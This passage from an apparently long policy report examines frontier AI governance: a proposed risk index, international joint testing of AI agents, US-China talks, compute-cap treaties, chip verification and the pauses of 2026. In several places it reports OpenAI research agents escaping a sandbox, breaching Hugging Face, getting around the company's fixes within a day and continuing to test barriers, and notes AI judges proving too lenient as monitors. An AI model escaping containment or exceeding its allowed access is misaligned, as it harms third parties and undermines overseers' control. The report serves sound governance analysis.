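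Because autonomy is measured against the industry's leader, a rival's release can lower a model's ECAR. A model with a C of 10^26 FLOP, an A of 0.8 and an R of 0.5 has an ECAR of 4 × 10^25. If a rival releases a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, the first model's A falls to 0.4 and its ECAR halves. Its developer could then face looser controls even though the model is as dangerous as before.

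The same feature could hide the build-up that the system is supposed to detect. If every company's models became twice as autonomous in a year, every A would stay the same, and the combined ECAR would rise only as much as compute did. Mehta also proposes watching scores on tests of agents and tightening controls immediately if a model crosses a preset danger threshold. Those measures would probably detect such a surge, but ECAR was designed to do that. Measuring autonomy against a fixed reference, such as the best system of 2026, would be simpler.

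Reach (R) is hard to judge before something goes wrong. OpenAI's research model was in a sandbox and had no customers, so its R would have been close to zero until its agents escaped. Mehta anticipates this problem and sets a minimum R for highly capable models, but how well this protects against it depends on how high the minimum is.

Mehta calls the access weights illustrative placeholders and leaves the operational details to the pilot, which is reasonable for a first proposal. As a result, nobody can yet say whether a given CRTH or ARS is good enough, or how much a developer should give up when a score is bad.

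### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Bank supervisors had far better data for choosing thresholds than is available for frontier AI. Under the international Basel rules, a credit gap of two percentage points, meaning that debt is two points above trend, is a signal for banks to start building extra capital. The suggested amount reaches its maximum at ten points. Researchers could check these figures against decades of banking crises in many countries. Frontier AI has not yet caused a catastrophe that could be used to calibrate thresholds, and METR already has difficulty measuring the best models with its tests.

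Supervisors can also act on what they find, by inspecting a bank's records, ordering it to raise capital or, as a last resort, closing it. Mehta acknowledges that the two American agencies that have been proposed to run the AI system cannot require incident reports or enforce anything. The EU's AI Office has such powers, but has used them only since August.

The most fundamental difference is that bank capital absorbs losses after a mistake has happened. A bank with $8 of capital for every $100 of loans can lose $5 and survive. Red-team hours and audits may make a failure less likely, but they don't absorb the losses if one occurs. The closest equivalents to capital are backups, manual procedures and a second supplier that can take over within hours. Most of these belong to the model's users, whom Mehta's indicators do not cover.

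Shared indicators can create the problem they measure. Before 2008, banks had to hold little capital against mortgage securities with top credit ratings, so many banks bought them and lost money at the same time. If every AI company trained its models to do well on the same ARS tests, all of the companies would be exposed to any flaw in those tests.

Financial supervisors can use some of their methods without measuring AI alignment. A regulator can already ask each bank which AI model it uses, what it uses the model for, and how long it could operate without it. If 80 out of 100 banks named the same model for fraud checks, and 60 of those named backups on the same cloud service, the regulator would know which outage to rehearse first.

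## International coordination and proposals to slow or halt development

Since 2024, a network of public institutes has compared ways of testing AI models. Its members come from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name, and Britain became its coordinator, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). The network cannot give developers orders, and China is not a member. Frontier developers have no equivalent of the colleges of regulators that supervise cross-border banks.

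### Three joint tests

The members have run three joint tests, and the largest, from July 2025, covered AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine of the ten members as participants, all but the United States. One group gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether they would leak sensitive information or go along with fraud. The agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks. The highest safety rate in any language was 57% for one model and 35% for the other, although some narrower sets of tasks reached 60–70%. In an earlier test of ordinary conversation, the highest safety rates were about 99%. The models and tasks differed, but the gap suggests that a model that chats safely may not act safely once it has tools.

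The group also had two other AI models judge the agents' behaviour, and these disagreed with human reviewers 23% and 28% of the time and were too lenient in most languages. The models date from 2025, but frontier developers still rely on AI to monitor AI systems, so the test is worth repeating with newer models. In a second group's tests of hacking ability, agents ran into faults in the test machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so some low scores may have reflected those faults.

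The members wanted to improve their methods, not rate products, and they kept the models anonymous. The work led to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators that the network finished in July 2026. The network will turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It therefore had no finished guide to testing agents in the month OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. Its members also remain competitors. NIST wrote in February 2026 that the American institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

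### Washington and Beijing

Contacts between the United States and China are newer and more limited. President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 that their governments should talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the term "SI".

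Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents. He also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

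A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover or how the side receiving an alert should respond. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

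The Hugging Face breach shows how that could happen. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese hospital network instead, an early call from Washington could have calmed the situation. But by OpenAI's account, the company took a week after the attack to work out that its own agents were responsible. A government can use the channel to send a warning only after a developer has found the problem and told it, and the US federal government demands such reports but has no penalty for failing to provide them.

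Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account includes no military agreement. Bessent also used both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which would be very different commitments.

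At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

### China's position

China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, a foreign ministry spokesman said in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). In November, responding to news that the United States and nine other countries had signed a declaration on AI, the ministry called AI the common property of humanity and objected to closed, exclusive groups, Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reports. China has also been building its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries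 signed an agreement to found in Shanghai in July. Its stated purposes include safe and fair AI development.

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, or take-off, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

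These statements weaken the common claim that Chinese officials do not take loss of control seriously. However, an essay in a theory journal does not bind the government, and none of the statements includes an offer to slow AI development.

### Monitoring is ahead of response

In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) compared how ready 24 countries were for frontier AI risks at the end of August. They scored public evidence on 22 indicators and counted the countries with "relatively stable arrangements" for each.

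| Capability | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Spotting and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Independent verification and compliance reviews | Over 40% |
| Emergency response, recovery and review afterwards | About 40% |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Under 30% |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | About a quarter |
| Limits on what deployed systems may do | About a fifth |

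Many governments could notice a dangerous change but lack a settled plan for dealing with it. Overall, the 13 high-income countries were better prepared than the rest, and the eight upper-middle-income countries, including China and Brazil, scored about the same as the three poorer ones.

Qiao and colleagues do not rank countries, and they chose the sample partly for how much public information was available. They count a published emergency plan as evidence of readiness even if nobody has practised it. Two of the project's three leaders work at Chinese institutions, and its contributors include Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, though many contributors come from other countries. The finding that response lags behind monitoring is more useful than any single percentage, since it also fits Australia's slow handling of OpenAI's Medicare warning.

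### Options for countries without frontier developers

Most governments cannot pause a frontier model because nobody trains one on their territory. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) considers this problem for Europe, whose AI companies are six to 12 months behind the frontier and which hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Negele and colleagues think AI could plausibly match people at most economically useful mental work between 2030 and 2040, or sooner. They conclude that Europe is underprepared and may have to choose between dependence on foreign systems and economic decline relative to its rivals.

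Negele and colleagues describe three areas of policy options for governments. Governments can build institutions that track frontier AI, so that they know of a take-off before it is in the news. They can strengthen their place in the supply chain to gain some bargaining power. They can also work on agreements that keep relations between the major powers stable. The second option is hardest for small countries. Negele and colleagues judge that even Europe has limited influence, although it is home to the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

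The main recommendation is that the European Commission's president should order a report on preparedness, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness. Draghi's report took about a year. If the new one took as long, its evidence would be badly out of date by publication at the recent pace of AI progress. Governments can name a contact for AI developers, join the network's tests or rehearse an incident with their neighbours without waiting for such a report. Kenya has no frontier developer, but it contributed new tasks and Kiswahili translations to the network's agent test. Qiao and colleagues cite Polaris II as an example of an exercise, in which the World Health Organization rehearsed a disease outbreak with several countries in April 2026.

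### Three ways to stop a take-off

Each of the three main types of proposal for a rapid take-off relies on a different signal that AI development has become too dangerous.

| | Pause at a capability threshold | Treaty capping training compute | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model passes an agreed test of dangerous ability | A training run would exceed a set amount of compute | A state appears close to AI that would let it dominate others |
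| Who acts | The developer stops, on its own or on a government's order | Member governments refuse permission | Rival states |
| How anyone checks | Tests and access to internal models | Chip registers, inspections and records of training | Espionage |
| On a breach | Loss of reputation now; fines or loss of chips if governments agreed on them | Sanctions first, and in the strictest version force | Cyberattacks, then possibly strikes on data centres |

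#### Thresholds

A limited version of the threshold pause already exists. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to define risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The companies choose the thresholds and judge whether they have crossed them. Governments at the summit planned to work out shared thresholds before a meeting in Paris in February 2025, but did not adopt any there. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal by scientists and former politicians, asked for an international agreement by the end of 2026, but governments had not reached one by early December.

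A threshold is attractive because it leaves most AI development alone. If governments agreed to stop any developer that used its AI to double the pace of its own research, today's companies could continue until they reached that point, and any that never did would lose nothing. But someone has to test for the threshold in time, and the network's members found that small changes in method can greatly alter a test's result. A developer might also avoid the tests most likely to trigger a pause.

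#### A compute cap

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. That limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so the treaty would stop new frontier training. Members would register chip clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and keep them in monitored buildings.

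Such a low limit would make cheating slow. A hidden cluster of 16 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But thirty such clusters working together could do it in two months, so inspectors would also have to look for groups of small sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

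#### Deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) assumes that rival states do not trust each other. It argues that a state which saw a rival close to decisive AI superiority would sabotage the project instead of waiting to be dominated. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The attacks could begin with covert interference in a training run and escalate to strikes on data centres. If every state expected this, none would gain by racing ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres away from cities.

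The scheme's great advantage is that it needs no treaty, but its trigger is even harder to observe than a capability threshold. A nuclear launch is visible within minutes, whereas Anthropic, even with full access to its own records, struggles to estimate how much AI speeds up its research, and a foreign spy would know less. The scenario in *AI 2027* goes from automated coding to superintelligence in nine months, which would leave little time to confirm a suspicion and agree on a response.

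Covert sabotage would also make ordinary failures look suspicious. If a training run collapsed because of a software fault, its owner might blame a rival and retaliate. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing would help, but a state that relied on covert sabotage would have a reason to lie through it.

### What inspectors could verify

Chips are the easiest part to verify. They are physical objects, few companies can make the most advanced ones, and each can carry a serial number. Inspectors could record new chips at the factory and later check that a random sample was where its owner said. If a fraction f of registered chips were missing or misused, and inspectors examined n at random, their chance of finding at least one would be

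1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips are misused, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. The required sample is nearly the same whether the country has 100,000 chips or ten million. The method does not cover chips that were never registered, including those that were smuggled or made in undeclared factories. Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build its own supply. A register based on American sales would therefore miss a growing share of China's computing power.

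Large data centres are hard to hide. One with 100,000 advanced chips can draw more than 100 megawatts, and satellite images can show its cooling equipment and power lines, but not whether the machines inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Developers can also spread work over several smaller sites, though this slows the work somewhat.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes a way to inspect training runs more closely. Chips would occasionally save a short digital fingerprint of the model they are working on, and the developer would keep records of how it trained each model. Inspectors would later take fingerprints from a sample of chips, ask the developer which training run each belongs to, and recompute a small part of that run to test whether the records are genuine. This would let them verify how much compute a run used without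 watching it live.

The method would need secure hardware that rivals trusted and a way to recompute results without revealing trade secrets. Reinforcement learning makes verification harder because much of it consists of a model attempting tasks, which looks much like ordinary use. The developer adjusts the model only after those attempts. Inspectors would have to check for these adjustments, because the amount of computing alone would not reveal them.

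### Why algorithmic progress is the hard case

A fixed cap on training compute becomes less effective as better training methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Satellites and chip registers cannot detect such improvements, which may be only a few lines of code.

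A model that needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train is 500 times over the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues. If algorithmic progress halved the compute needed every eight months, nine halvings would bring the model under the cap in about six years. If AI made algorithmic progress four times faster, this would take 18 months. At the 25-fold speed that *AI 2027* gives its superhuman researcher, it would take less than three months. Progress would probably slow if researchers had less compute for experiments, but nobody knows by how much.

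The cap also leaves existing models in place. Companies could still run them on permitted chips to search for better methods, so the treaty might stop new frontier training but not AI research. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban some kinds of research as well. Governments could question researchers, protect whistleblowers and monitor what the most capable models are used for. These checks might deter a large company, but they would miss a small team determined to hide, and many countries would reject so much surveillance of scientists. Lowering the cap every year is less intrusive, but over time it would also restrict hospitals and universities with no interest in frontier AI.

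### The pauses of 2026

Actual pauses have been much smaller than those proposed. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). This shows that a developer can stop one risky type of training without closing down. But OpenAI chose which work to stop and for how long, and two weeks was short enough to plan around.

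OpenAI went further in the next pause, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that frontier training now has no live internet access, that OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the barriers, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A pause of this kind is therefore technically possible, and a company can use it to fix a specific problem. The eleven-day delay was also short, at about a tenth of the time it takes for the length of tasks AI can do to double.

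According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026), *The New York Times* reported in early December that the NSA had asked the two companies to pause research on cryptography and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In their joint statement of 5 December, they did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping people develop new attacks.

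The request shows that a government can reach the relevant companies quickly when it sees a direct threat to its own security, but not that asking is enough. The NSA's aim also differed from OpenAI's, since the agency reportedly wanted to monitor the work as it continued, not to stop it until it was safe. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies.

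OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence about an international pause because the company faced almost none of the usual obstacles. It could see its own computers, so it needed no inspectors. Its managers could enforce the order on their own staff and lift it at any time. It was also protecting itself from a problem in its own systems. In an international pause, each government would give up the benefits of development while fearing that another had secretly continued. A better trial would have two rival companies stop the same kind of training for a month, with the same outside assessor checking both.

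### A halt through the courts

Some campaigners want a court to impose a halt that governments have not. On 12 November nonprofits including Public Citizen, an American consumer group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

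That law lets judges order a business to stop an unfair practice, but private plaintiffs normally have to show that they lost money or property because of it, which is hard to do when the harm is a future danger to everyone. A judge would also have to decide which models count as too advanced, a threshold that governments have failed to agree on. Even a complete victory would leave Chinese developers free to continue. The suit may achieve more if it gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents, which could show what the companies knew about their risks.

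### The case for and against slowing

Bessent argues, as opponents of slowing development usually do, that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If only the careful developers stop, the least careful may reach the most powerful systems first. This argument is strong against a long pause by one country but weaker against a short one. It is weaker still if China is "probably many years behind" in chips, as Bessent believes, because the United States could then lose a few weeks and still be ahead.

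A halt could also make AI development harder to monitor. Companies might move training abroad, stop publishing their methods or keep their best models for internal use, and outside assessors would lose access. If a cap on training lasted three years while factories kept producing chips, developers could use the stockpile to start far larger runs when the cap ended, and progress might jump. A treaty that also limited chip production could reduce this risk, but chipmakers and their governments would oppose it much more strongly.

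The opposing risk is that people cannot supervise what they are building. In July, OpenAI's agents got around the company's fixes within a day. Diplomacy is slower. In the six months between the announcement of AI talks in May and mid-November, the United States and China agreed on an incident channel but did not say publicly who would answer it. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks AI can do would have more than tripled in that time. If AI research itself accelerates, governments that wait for proof of danger before negotiating will probably finish too late.

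The objections that a halt would give up a lead or encourage hidden work apply mainly to long or one-sided halts. They are a poor reason to oppose chip registers, tested shutdown systems or a staffed incident channel, since none of these requires anyone to stop. Without them, a government that decided it needed a pause would have to build the means to enforce it while the take-off was under way.
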